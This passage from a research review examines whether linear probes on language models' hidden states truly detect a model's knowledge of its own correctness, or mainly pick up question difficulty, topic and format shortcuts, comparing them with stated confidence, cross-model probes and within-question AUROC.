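On TriviaQA, the question-only baseline beat the probe in five of the six models, and a more flexible version using decision trees beat it in all six. On the new factual questions, the order reversed in almost every case. One would expect this if the baseline had learned more patterns specific to TriviaQA than the probe had.

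The probe also beat stated confidence in 23 of the 24 comparisons on the four new datasets other than GSM8K. The exception was arithmetic for Llama 3.3 70B, where stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.913 and the probe 0.835. But stated confidence was a weak baseline here. The models had to predict their success before answering, and several of the AUROCs for stated confidence were within 0.002 of 0.5, which suggests that those models gave almost every question the same number. Some models answered "I don't know" to some questions, which counted as wrong, and the probe tended to score these questions lowest. Part of the probe's success therefore came from predicting when a model would decline to answer.

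On GSM8K, all three methods were close to chance. Classifiers trained on GSM8K itself reached an accuracy of 0.65 to 0.67, compared with about 0.50 for those trained on TriviaQA. The hidden states therefore contained some information about success on these problems, but evidently along a different direction from the one learned on TriviaQA. Xi and colleagues found that ranking transferred from trivia to mathematics, but their probe used the hidden state after the model had written out its reasoning. By then the model may have run into difficulties that no probe could detect from the problem alone. The studies also used different models and problems, so timing may not fully explain the different results.

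A good AUROC did not guarantee a usable cut-off. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues turned the scores into yes-or-no predictions with a cut-off chosen on TriviaQA. For Ministral 8B on the city questions, the AUROC was 0.840 but the accuracy of these predictions was only 0.500, compared with 0.774 for a direction and cut-off learned from city questions. For Llama 3.3 70B on arithmetic, accuracy was 0.520 with the TriviaQA cut-off and 0.943 with a direction and cut-off learned from arithmetic. The scores on the new questions had shifted as a group relative to the old cut-off. A system that accepts answers above a fixed score would therefore fail in these cases, even though the ranking was largely preserved.

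Transfer also depends on the training data. Directions learned from TriviaQA transferred best overall, probably because its questions cover many subjects, though directions from narrower datasets sometimes transferred well too. The number of training questions mattered less. About 2,560 TriviaQA questions gave results as good as the full training set of 48,540, and more questions did not help on GSM8K.

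### Raw hidden states and compressed features

A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, many of which reflect the subject or format of the text. Compressing it into a few general measures may discard useful information, but it also leaves fewer patterns specific to one subject or format for the probe to learn. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 possible probe inputs under the same conditions, using five models and seven datasets in three formats: short answers, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice.

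The table below gives AUROCs for linear probes on four kinds of input. Two are raw hidden states. The third, the lookback ratio, measures how much of the model's attention goes to the prompt relative to its own answer, for each attention head. The fourth, internal variance, consists of only three numbers: two measures of how much the hidden states differ between layers, and the average uncertainty of the model's next-token probabilities. The first column is an average over all five models, and the other two cover only Qwen-3-8B.

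| Input to the probe | Same dataset | New dataset, same format | New format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, averaged over layers and tokens | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Hidden state, last layer and token | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |

On familiar data, none of the more elaborate inputs clearly beat the averaged hidden states. The averaged hidden states also held up fairly well on new datasets in the same format, but they lost most of their advantage over chance when the format changed. The three-number summary lost very little. Researchers who tested only on familiar data would therefore choose the wrong input for a system that has to handle several kinds of question.

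The advantage of compression is less general than it appears in the table. In Gemma 3 12B, several compressed inputs also held up better than raw hidden states, but the ranking of individual inputs changed substantially. Very small inputs can also be unstable. Used alone, one of the two layer measures in internal variance had an average AUROC of 0.529 on familiar data and 0.661 on new formats. Srey and colleagues don't treat this as a real improvement. With only one number as input, a probe mainly learns whether high values mean right or wrong, and probes trained on different datasets sometimes learned opposite rules.

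The study also trained probes on all seven datasets together and tested them on individual claims in longer texts about people, books, cities and other subjects. The best probes, trained without any labels from these texts, did about as well on average as measures that need no training, such as token probability and sampling agreement. But for some combinations of input and subject, probes performed close to chance. The study shows which probes transfer better, but it doesn't test whether they keep their lead over the model's stated confidence.

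### How the labels affect transfer

The method used to grade training answers also affects what a probe learns. Srey and colleagues trained probes on labels from word overlap with the reference answer, from a model that scores factual consistency, and from a language model acting as a judge. Probes trained on the judge's labels had the highest AUROCs, and those labels were also much closer to human grades. On the science questions in SciQ, the judge agreed with a person on 94% of answers, while one common word-overlap measure agreed on 55%. The judge also labelled the test answers, which favours probes trained on its labels, but the comparison with human grades suggests that most of the gain came from better labels.

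*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* instead changes the question the probe has to answer. After each of the model's answers, the researchers add the word "True" or "False". The probe has to predict whether the added word matches the answer's real correctness:

| | "True" added | "False" added |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | match | mismatch |
| Wrong answer | mismatch | match |

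The training set contains equal numbers of all four classes. A long answer is as likely to be a match as a mismatch, so length alone can't predict the label, and neither can the added word. The researchers trained small neural networks on TriviaQA in three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and compared them with networks trained on ordinary right-or-wrong labels. The first AUROC in each pair is for the four-class probe:

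| Model | TriviaQA | HaluEval (new) | PopQA (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.759 / 0.769 | 0.745 / 0.654 | 0.653 / 0.541 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.687 / 0.752 | 0.710 / 0.694 | 0.678 / 0.642 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.732 / 0.615 | 0.678 / 0.607 | 0.573 / 0.585 |

The ordinary probes did better on TriviaQA in two of the three models, but the four-class probes did better in five of the six tests on new datasets. This fits the idea that ordinary labels make a probe more likely to learn shortcuts. However, the four-class probes read the hidden state at an added word, "True" or "False", while the ordinary probes read it at the end of the answer. The added word may prompt the model to evaluate the answer, which could improve transfer regardless of the labels.

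The balancing also doesn't remove shortcuts as completely as the paper claims. Suppose 70% of short answers are right and 70% of long ones are wrong. A probe could then predict a match whenever "True" follows a short answer or "False" follows a long one, and be right 70% of the time. Neither length nor the added word predicts the label alone, but the two together do, and a neural network can learn to combine them.

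It is also unclear whether more complex probes transfer better. The neural networks here beat linear probes in five of the six tests on new datasets, but Srey and colleagues found that more complex probes generally transferred worse. The amount of training data may explain the difference, since Srey and colleagues had about 800 training answers per dataset, while the four-class probes had at least 643,000 training examples.

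### Signs of difficulty that also transfer

A probe that still works on a new dataset can't be relying only on patterns specific to the old one. But it may not be measuring the model's assessment of its own answer either, because some signs of difficulty are similar across datasets. In the birth-year test by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, the questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly with the highest probe scores were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and those with the lowest were about the actor Jim Carter and the film-maker David Keith. One of the highest scores for a wrong answer was for the question about A. A. Milne, a famous writer whose birth year the model missed by ten years. Almost any language model's training data will include more about Darwin than about Keith, so a probe that measured only how well known the subject of a question is would do well on this test,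 and could also do well on questions about cities.

The poor transfer of the question-only baseline doesn't rule out this explanation. That baseline used another model's summary of the question, which may represent fame or difficulty in a form less useful on new subjects. The probe could then do better because its measure of difficulty transfers better, rather than because it detects knowledge specific to the model being tested.

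## Predicting correctness from the question alone or from another model

The fame of a question's subject is only one clue to whether a model will answer it correctly. Hard questions and unfamiliar topics produce more errors, so a probe can do well just by recognising what kind of question the model is reading. At least four things about a question help to predict whether a model will get it right:

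| Source of information | Example | What else could predict it |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty for everyone | A problem that takes eight steps instead of two | Human ratings, other models, sometimes the wording |
| Familiarity of the topic or entity | Charles Darwin's birth year rather than David Keith's | The names in the question, other models trained on similar text |
| Question format | A yes-or-no question, where a guess is right half the time | The wording |
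| The model's own recall | A fact that this model retained and a similar model did not | Only grades of the model's own attempts |

A probe's predictions support the claim that a model knows something about itself only if they draw on the model's own recall. To isolate the contribution of recall, researchers compare the probe with predictors that use only the question's text, or with probes on another model's hidden states.

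### Topic and format shortcuts

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, looked for such clues in the datasets used to test probes. ParaRel, for example, has about 25,000 factual prompts in 31 subject areas, and Llama 3 8B gets nearly everything right in some areas and nearly everything wrong in others. Suppose a dataset has two subjects of equal size, and a model correctly answers 90% of the questions on one and 10% on the other. A predictor that recognises only the subject has an AUROC of 0.9 × 0.9 + ½ × (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.90, although it can't distinguish between questions on the same subject.

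Some of the differences between subjects come from grading. ParaRel accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, though he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A probe can learn that answers to questions about fields of work are often marked wrong, regardless of what the model knows. Accuracy also varies with question format. On Mintaka, a trivia dataset with several question types, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions, 55% of those asking for a name and 40% of those asking for a number.

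To estimate how much these clues contribute, Seo and colleagues used Sentence-BERT, a small language model with 22.7 million parameters that turns a sentence into a vector. They trained a classifier on its vectors to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. Such a small model knows few facts, but it captures the subject and format of a question well. They trained another classifier, the probe, on Llama's hidden states just before the answer. They then repeated the test on versions of the datasets with fewer shortcuts, for example by training and testing on different subject areas. The AUROCs were:

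| Dataset | Sentence encoder | Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, original | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| Mintaka, original | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 |
| Mintaka, new subjects, no yes-or-no or number questions | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 |
| Explain (requests to describe something), original | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
| Explain, new subjects | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

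On the original ParaRel, most of the probe's success required no information about Llama. On new subjects, the encoder's performance fell almost to chance and the probe lost much of its AUROC, but the probe still outperformed the encoder in every row.

Token probability predicted correctness better than the probe on new subjects. Seo and colleagues told Llama to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. This score had an AUROC of 0.692 on the original ParaRel and 0.731 on new subjects. It also beat the probe on the stricter version of Mintaka (0.755 against 0.728), but not on Explain. A probe's advantage over scores based on a model's outputs can therefore depend on shortcuts in the dataset.

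### Subtracting the question's contribution

Seo and colleagues treat the differences in the table as a measure of self-awareness:

contribution of the model's own state ≈ score of the probe − score of the sentence encoder

This assumes that information about the question and information about the model make separate contributions that add up to the probe's score. AUROC doesn't behave this way, because a predictor that already ranks well has less room to improve. Suppose the two kinds of information are independent and each gives normally distributed scores, with the same spread for right and wrong answers. If z is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with a probability equal to the AUROC, then the best combination of the two satisfies

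z² (both) = z² (question) + z² (model)

If a model-side signal has an AUROC of 0.70 on its own, adding it to a question-side predictor with an AUROC of 0.826 would give 0.859, a gain of 0.033. With a question-side AUROC of 0.576, the result would be 0.712, a gain of 0.136. The same information about the model appears about four times as large when the question is less predictive of correctness.

Seo and colleagues infer that probes make more use of information about the model on some of the stricter datasets, because the differences there are larger. The calculation above shows that this doesn't follow. Under its assumptions, the ParaRel results would correspond to a model-side signal that falls from 0.78 on the original dataset to 0.69 on new subjects.

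The subtraction also assumes that the encoder captures everything about the question that Llama's hidden state does. A small encoder probably captures little about how obscure a person is or how many steps a problem needs. Anything it misses counts as Llama's self-awareness, even if a larger encoder could have captured it.

### Word counts, length and probes

An even simpler baseline is a TF-IDF classifier, which counts the words in the question and gives rare words more weight. The audit of Qwen2.5 models by Ghosh and colleagues included 11 usable tests on factual questions. In nine of them, this classifier scored at least as high as the probe at the first layer where the probe's signal appeared, usually layer 1 or 2. On PopQA, the classifier's AUROCs ranged from 0.79 to 0.89.

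At their best layers, the probes beat word counts in all 11 tests, by 0.04 to 0.13 AUROC. Some of that lead comes from choosing the best of 21 layers on the same 100 or so questions used to score the probes. Word counts did poorly on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.63, compared with 0.68 to 0.75 for the best probes. But these probes predicted whether a model's repeated answers would agree, so the audit is only indirect evidence about correctness.

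Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, did predict correctness, with results more favourable to probes. They trained linear probes on hidden states at the end of the prompt to predict success in mathematics and programming. The probes beat word counts and question length in 12 of the 14 settings with complete figures. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics, for example, the probe's AUROC was 0.84, against 0.64 for word counts and 0.61 for length. The mathematics figures are averages over three datasets, one of which has only 30 test problems, so small differences mean little. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), which studies how robust a reasoning model's answers are, also reports a probe that beats problem length and a measure of how familiar the text is to the model.

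These baselines are weak, though, because a short problem in plain words can be very hard. A probe could beat word counts just by measuring difficulty better. To tell whether it does more than that, we first need to know how much information about difficulty the hidden states contain.

### Reading difficulty from hidden states

Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, trained a linear probe to predict the difficulty labels of competition mathematics problems from the last token of the prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, its average prediction was 2.7 for problems labelled 3 and 9.6 for those labelled 9. It also gave low scores to GSM8K's school problems, which were not in its training data. Models got fewer problems right as the labelled difficulty rose, so a probe like this one would help to predict correctness even without training on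 correctness labels.

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained similar probes on 60 models. The highest rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.88 on problems from the AMC, a school mathematics competition, and 0.58 on GSM8K. The AMC difficulty scores came from students' results, and the GSM8K scores came from language models' results. The two sets of problems also differ in many other ways, so the gap doesn't show that difficulty for humans is easier to decode than difficulty for models.

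Lugoloobi and colleagues removed that problem by predicting both kinds of difficulty on the same AMC questions. For each model, they estimated its own success rate from repeated attempts. The first figure in each pair is the rank correlation for the probe, and the second is for word counts:

| Model | Difficulty for students | Model's own success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 / 0.72 | 0.64 / 0.47 |
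| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 / 0.72 | 0.64 / 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.84 / 0.74 | 0.58 / 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 0.83 / 0.74 | 0.50 / 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 0.83 / 0.74 | 0.40 / 0.25 |

A model's hidden states predicted how hard students find a problem much better than they predicted whether the model would solve it. For GPT-OSS-20B, the labels probably explain some of the difference. Its success rates come from only five attempts per problem, so they can take only six values, and more problems tie at 100% as the model reasons longer and solves more of them. But the Qwen models made 50 attempts per problem, and their success was still harder to predict than human difficulty.

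The probes picked up more than human difficulty. At all three reasoning levels, they were better than the students' results at predicting whether GPT-OSS-20B's most common answer would be correct. As reasoning increased, the correlation between the probes' predictions and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. But a problem can be easy for students and hard for language models in general, so showing that the probes measure something specific to one model requires comparing it with a second model, not only with people.

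### Training one model to predict another

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested whether language models are better than other models at predicting their own correctness. They fine-tuned models on roughly 10,000 graded answers to MMLU questions and tested them on about 3,500 more. Some of the fine-tuned models saw only the question, and others also saw the answering model's full response. The AUROCs for two pairs of models of similar size were:

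| Predictor sees | Model that answers | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| Question only | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.753 |
| Question only | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.730 | 0.737 |
| Question only | Llama3.1-8B | 0.728 | 0.703 |
| Question and response | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.838 | 0.784 |
| Question and response | Llama3-70B | 0.788 | 0.875 |
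| Question and response | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.791 | 0.790 |
| Question and response | Llama3.1-8B | 0.775 | 0.804 |

Qwen2.5-72B predicted whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct much better than Llama did when the predictor could see the response. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, which lets it check whether an answer is true. Without the response, Qwen lost that advantage and the two models did about equally well.

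The paper's main comparison for this setting uses accuracy instead of AUROC. Llama3-70B predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's with 78.2%. But Llama gets about 78% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting success would be about as accurate as either model. On AUROC, that constant prediction would score only 0.5, the same as chance.

Averaging over each swapped pair cancels differences in strength between the models, because each model predicts its own correctness once and the other model's once. From the question alone, the average AUROC was 0.742 for self-prediction and 0.731 for cross-prediction. With the response, it was 0.798 for self-prediction and 0.813 for cross-prediction. Both differences are small, and they have opposite signs. A slight disadvantage in judging one's own responses would fit the experiments described earlier in which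 models favoured their own answers, but the differences could also be noise.

Because fine-tuning might have hidden an advantage that the original models had, Xiao and colleagues also had five models judge their own and one another's answers without training. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five models' answers. Its AUROC was 0.794 on its own answers and between 0.819 and 0.844 on the others'. Gemma 3 4B also did worse on its own answers (0.587) than on any of the other models' (0.633 to 0.736).

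A single predictor trained on the graded answers of eight models did even better. Its AUROC on Qwen3-8B's answers was 0.867, compared with 0.835 for Qwen3-8B trained only on its own graded answers. In a version that saw the question and the chosen option, removing the answering model's name lowered AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847, so most of what predicted correctness was evidently common to all eight models.

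These results don't rule out self-knowledge in a frozen hidden state. Fine-tuning trains a whole model to predict correctness, and the model may learn to use general knowledge of the subject instead of an internal signal that a linear probe could read. The general predictor also had eight times as much training data as each single-model predictor.

### Probing another model's hidden states

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) made the comparison using probes. They had Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B answer questions from three factual datasets and two mathematics datasets. To predict whether Llama would be right, for example, they trained one probe on Llama's hidden states at the end of the question, and others on the states of Qwen, Gemma and a separate embedding model reading the same question. The training labels for all these probes recorded whether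 Llama's answers were correct. A self-probe reads the answering model's own states, and a cross-model probe reads another language model's.

On the full test sets, self-probes beat the best cross-model probe only for Gemma on the factual datasets, by about 0.02 AUROC. Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best for predicting the other two models' correctness, so the advantage probably reflects richer representations of the question rather than information about its own memory. In mathematics, even the embedding model matched the self-probes.

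Ashuach and colleagues argue that this comparison can miss self-knowledge because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. Suppose two models each get half the questions right, and their correctness matches on 80% of them. If the second model's hidden state perfectly predicted its own correctness and contained no other information, a probe trained on it would still predict the first model's correctness with an AUROC of 0.80. A cross-model probe can therefore do well by using the other model's knowledge of itself.

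The researchers' solution was to train the probes on all questions but test them only where one model was right and the other wrong. On these disagreements, self-probes did better in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, closing about 5% of the gap. This percentage is

(self-probe AUROC − cross-model AUROC) / (1 − cross-model AUROC)

so a self-probe at 0.525 would close 5% of the gap above a cross-model probe at 0.50. When Ashuach and colleagues added a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as a source of cross-model probes, the leads for the original three models were between 0.015 and 0.034 AUROC, averaged over layers. Seven of the nine remained statistically significant.

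The self-probes were still poor predictors on these questions. The reported leads and percentages imply layer-averaged AUROCs of roughly 0.50 to 0.57. The leads rose to 0.03 to 0.08 at the best layers, but the self-probes' AUROCs would still have been below 0.6. If the models encoded whether they could recall these answers, little of that information was readable before they answered.

On factual questions, the self-probes' lead over cross-model probes was near zero in early layers and became reliably positive a quarter to two fifths of the way through the models, which fits the idea that the lead depends on recalling facts. Self-probes did no better than cross-model probes on MATH, a set of competition problems, and did worse in the three original models on the school problems of GSM1K. Mathematical difficulty may lie mostly in the problem, or the probes may have been applied too early,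 since they read only the question, before the model began its answer.

Ashuach and colleagues also tested how much of the signal came from the names and nouns in a question. They reduced each question to a list of those words and gave it to the model in a sentence beginning "This text discusses". Probes on the resulting hidden states kept 54 to 75% of the original probes' above-chance AUROC on the factual datasets and 76% on MATH, but none on GSM1K. The people, places or concepts named in a question therefore explain much of a probe's success. The test can't separate an entity's general fame from what this particular model has learned about it, because the list still passed through the model.

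### Why disagreements are an unusual test

Testing only on disagreements removes one bias but introduces another. In the example with 80% agreement, the second model's hidden state had an AUROC of 0.80 for predicting whether the first model is correct. On the disagreements, the second model is right exactly when the first is wrong, so the same signal has an AUROC of 0. A cross-model probe that learned to use the second model's self-knowledge will therefore do badly on these questions, while a self-probe will not have this problem. The self-probe can then score higher even if its own model has no self-knowledge.

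This can't fully explain the factual results. Self-probes did better in every pairing of the three models, whichever of the two was answering. If only one model had information about its own recall, the other two would show no gap when paired, so at least two of the models probably have some. But the gap on disagreements overstates the advantage of self-probes on ordinary questions, where they had little or none.

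Ashuach and colleagues considered whether the questions on which models disagree are harder. They argue that greater difficulty should hurt both kinds of probe equally, but the cross-model probes got much worse. This answers the objection about difficulty but not the one about misleading signals, which would also make cross-model probes worse.

Grading errors also concentrate in disagreements. Suppose two models truly agree on 84% of questions and the grader makes a mistake on 3% of each model's answers. They will appear to disagree on about 20% of questions, and about a quarter of those disagreements will be false. In the factual tests, a program searched each response of up to 32 tokens for an accepted answer. If one model tends to phrase its answers in a way that the program rejects, its own hidden states might predict that habit better than another model's do, giving the self-probe an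 advantage that reflects the model's phrasing rather than its knowledge.

### Has stated confidence faced the same tests?

In Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' test, the question-only baseline beat stated confidence for all six models on TriviaQA, the dataset whose labelled questions the baseline was trained on. Stated confidence can also fail when question difficulty is equal. In Kim and Kang's experiment, models barely preferred a right answer to another model's wrong answer to the same question.

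*Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence on how much of the information in stated confidence is shared between models. Its method finds 50 past tasks that resemble the current one and on which the model stated a similar confidence, then calculates the share the model got right. It averages this share with a new confidence that the model states after seeing some of its past results. Using another model's record usually made calibration only slightly worse, but it failed where the two models' errors differed. This result resembles the pattern in the probe experiments, although it concerns a correction to stated confidence, not the original number.

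Xiao and colleagues had Qwen3-32B state its confidence in answers written by two other models. Its stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.833 for Llama3.1-8B's answers and 0.725 for Gemma3-27B's. They don't report AUROCs for Llama's and Gemma's stated confidence in their own answers, so we can't tell from these results whether a model has an advantage in judging its own answers.

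A fair test would hold both signals to the same baseline. Researchers could train a strong question-only predictor, q, on the text of the questions and the records of several other models. They could then fit the following equation once with the probe's score as s and once with stated confidence, using the same labelled answers:

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × (log-odds from q) + c × s

The improvement over q alone in AUROC and Brier score on new questions would show how much each signal adds to what can be predicted from the question. Both signals should be taken at the same point, either before or after the answer.

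The baseline might still miss some kinds of difficulty, so the test should also swap models. Under the same prompt, a second model would state its confidence in the first model's answer, and a cross-model probe would read the second model's hidden states on the same text. Running every pair in both directions would cancel the stronger model's advantage. The researchers should report results on all questions as well as on disagreements. They should identify disagreements from several graded attempts so that fewer come from chance or grading errors.

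If the probe outperformed both baselines and stated confidence did not, that would be good evidence that the model has information about its own correctness that its stated confidence does not reflect. If neither outperformed them, the usual gap between the probe and stated confidence would mostly show that the probe had learned to recognise difficult questions. None of these studies compares both signals with both baselines.

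## Comparing answers while the question is held fixed

Researchers can sample several answers to the same question and check whether a score ranks the right ones above the wrong ones, instead of building a better question-only baseline. Because the answers share a question, its difficulty, topic and wording can't explain a good ranking.

### Splitting AUROC by question

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows how ordinary AUROC relates to this stricter test. AUROC is an average over pairs of one right and one wrong answer, some from a single question and the rest from two different questions. If λ is the share that come from a single question, the overall average is

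pooled AUROC = λ × within-question AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-question AUROC

A score that depends only on the question has a within-question AUROC of exactly 0.5. Suppose such a score has a between-question AUROC of 0.9, and λ is 0.1. The pooled AUROC is then 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.86, which looks good even though the score can't choose between two answers to the same question. Raising the within-question AUROC to 0.7 would raise the pooled AUROC only to 0.88.

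In practice λ is usually far below 0.1. With one graded answer per question there are no same-question pairs, so λ is 0. Sampling more answers hardly changes this. If N questions have k answers each, and S is the number of right answers to a question, then

λ = Σ S(k − S) / [Σ S × Σ (k − S)] ≤ 1 / N

The limit holds because the average of S(k − S) can't exceed its value at the average S. A λ of 0.1 therefore requires a test with ten questions or fewer. The main tests by Xi and colleagues used 1,000 questions with ten answers each, so λ was at most about 0.001 and the pooled AUROC was practically the same as the between-question AUROC.

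A probe can achieve a high between-question AUROC by measuring question difficulty alone, but detecting errors in individual answers can also raise this figure, because an answer with a detected error ranks lower against answers to other questions. The best possible question-only score is the model's true success rate on each question. A pooled AUROC therefore shows that a score contains information about the particular answer only if it exceeds the AUROC those success rates would achieve.

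### How far difficulty alone can go

To see how well a question-level score can predict success, Bulut used 192,315 public solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 mathematics problems. Each attempt's score was the share of the model's other attempts at the same problem that succeeded. For 92% of the problems there was only one other attempt, so the score was 0 or 1. The score predicted success with an AUROC of 0.873, without using the problem or the solution itself. According to Bulut, published probes on reasoning models have AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.95.

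Within a problem, this score ranks every wrong attempt above every right one, because leaving out a right attempt lowers the success rate of the rest. Its within-question AUROC is therefore 0, but λ is so small that this barely lowers the pooled AUROC.

On 64 graduate-level science questions, each with 256 attempts by Llama 3.3 70B, the same method reached an AUROC of 0.917. Published AUROCs of this size therefore don't require any information about the attempt itself. This isn't evidence of how probes work, since a probe has no access to the grades of other attempts at a new question.

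Bulut then rebuilt a probe by Joey David, who had reported an AUROC of 0.84 for predicting success from the first four tokens of a model's reasoning, using one attempt per problem. Bulut used public solutions by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The model had attempted 128 problems 256 times each. On eight attempts per problem, the pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to David's.

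For the within-problem test, Bulut used all 256 attempts at the 22 problems with enough right and wrong solutions. The same probe averaged 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527), with more weight on problems with more failures. Weighting by the number of right–wrong pairs, as the formula for pooled AUROC does, gives 0.515 (0.481 to 0.562). The probe also stayed near chance at nine later positions, up to 512 tokens.

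The pooled AUROC fell to 0.586 by the sixteenth token and to about 0.55 from the thirty-second token on. Bulut's explanation is that the hidden state just after the prompt still carries information about the problem, and that this information becomes harder to read as the model writes.

A probe trained on many problems may learn mainly to tell problems apart and miss a weaker signal about the individual attempt. In a follow-up that was not preregistered, Bulut subtracted each problem's average hidden state before training the probe. The within-problem AUROC was still 0.490 at four tokens, but it reached 0.556 at 32 tokens (0.522 to 0.588) and mostly stayed between 0.52 and 0.54 afterward.

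Bulut also trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems. In three problems, the probe could separate right from wrong attempts after four tokens, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92. These three accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of them, the failed attempts were typically four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning first. Some information about the attempt therefore exists even at the start, but it is concentrated in problems the model rarely gets wrong.

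These results come from one 7-billion-parameter model, mathematics problems and the first 512 tokens of reasoning. They provide little evidence about probes that read a finished answer. Bulut also ran a preregistered test on two small models, adding 15 measures from the first 512 tokens to a baseline of labelled difficulty, topic and simple text features. On 33 held-out runs, AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.85. The 95% interval for the change is −0.054 to 0.167, so the test found no clear gain but can't rule out a substantial one.

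### Choosing among finished answers

Xi and colleagues' probe reads the hidden state after the reasoning, just before the answer, where more information about the attempt should be available. They calculated its within-question AUROC on questions with both right and wrong answers among the ten samples. For Qwen3-14B, the results were:

| Dataset | Questions with mixed results | Probe | Answer frequency | Stated confidence | Probe, pooled AUROC |
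|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 266 | 0.743 | 0.706 | 0.639 | 0.948 |
| EntityQuestions | 234 | 0.700 | 0.683 | 0.601 | 0.913 |
| NQ-open | 361 | 0.587 | 0.610 | 0.558 | 0.826 |
| SimpleQA | 158 | 0.561 | 0.512 | 0.576 | 0.705 |
| All four | 1,019 | 0.650 | 0.637 | 0.596 | – |

Answer frequency, a form of sampling agreement, did about as well as the probe on Qwen and better than the probe on Ministral 3 8B. The overall figures on Ministral 3 8B were 0.669 for answer frequency, 0.637 for the probe and 0.544 for stated confidence.

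The probe's pooled AUROC therefore overstates how well it judges individual answers. But part of its lead over stated confidence remains when the question is held fixed. This remaining lead, 0.054 on Qwen and 0.093 on Ministral, can't be due to question difficulty. The training data may also have limited the probe's performance, because they contained roughly one answer per question and so gave it few direct examples of how right and wrong answers to the same question differ.

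A within-question AUROC of 0.65 is too low to pick out a rare right answer. Suppose a question has one right answer among 32, and the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal spread. A score with this AUROC would rank the right answer first about 9% of the time, compared with 3% for a random choice.

Xi and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each question and chose the one with the highest probe score. On TriviaQA, this gave Qwen an accuracy of 77.8%, compared with 77.1% for majority voting, which chooses the most common answer. At least one of the 32 answers was right for 87.9% of the questions, so that was the highest accuracy any method of choosing among them could reach. On NQ-open, the probe did worse than voting (45.8% against 49.2%), and the highest possible accuracy was 69.5%. Across two models and four datasets, the probe did better than voting in three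 comparisons and worse in five, mostly by small margins.

Confidence may be more useful for weighting votes. Xi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on probe scores. With 16 samples from that model, weighting each vote by stated confidence gave 79.1% accuracy, compared with 78.6% for ordinary voting, but the difference could be due to chance.

### Answers that are wrong every time

Within-question tests leave out every question that a model always gets wrong, because the model never gives a right answer to compare with the wrong ones. Sampling agreement also fails on these questions, since a model can repeat the same mistake in every sample. A probe that detected consistent mistakes would be valuable even if it couldn't choose among a model's varying answers.

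Wang (*Confidently Wrong*, 2026) looked for such a signal using questions about company filings. Three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters read an excerpt and calculated a figure such as a percentage change. Wang graded one answer per question, sampled eight more and called the first answer confident if all eight agreed with it. On FinQA, the larger of two datasets, 15 to 23% of the confident answers were wrong, depending on the model.

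Wang compared a linear probe with P(True) and with measures based on token probability. The AUROCs among confident FinQA answers were:

| Model | Best single output measure | Output measures combined | Probe before the answer | Probe over the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

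The combined measure was a classifier trained on the same labels as the probes, so the probes' lead doesn't come only from having labelled data. Wang didn't ask the models to state their confidence in words or numbers, so the study doesn't show whether the probes would beat stated confidence.

This design holds sampling agreement fixed but lets the question vary. Each confident answer comes from a different question, so λ is 0, and the probe could be recognising types of calculation that the model tends to get wrong. A probe applied before the model answered already had most or all of the lead, which supports this interpretation. Probing after the answer added about 0.04 for Qwen and Gemma and almost nothing for Llama.

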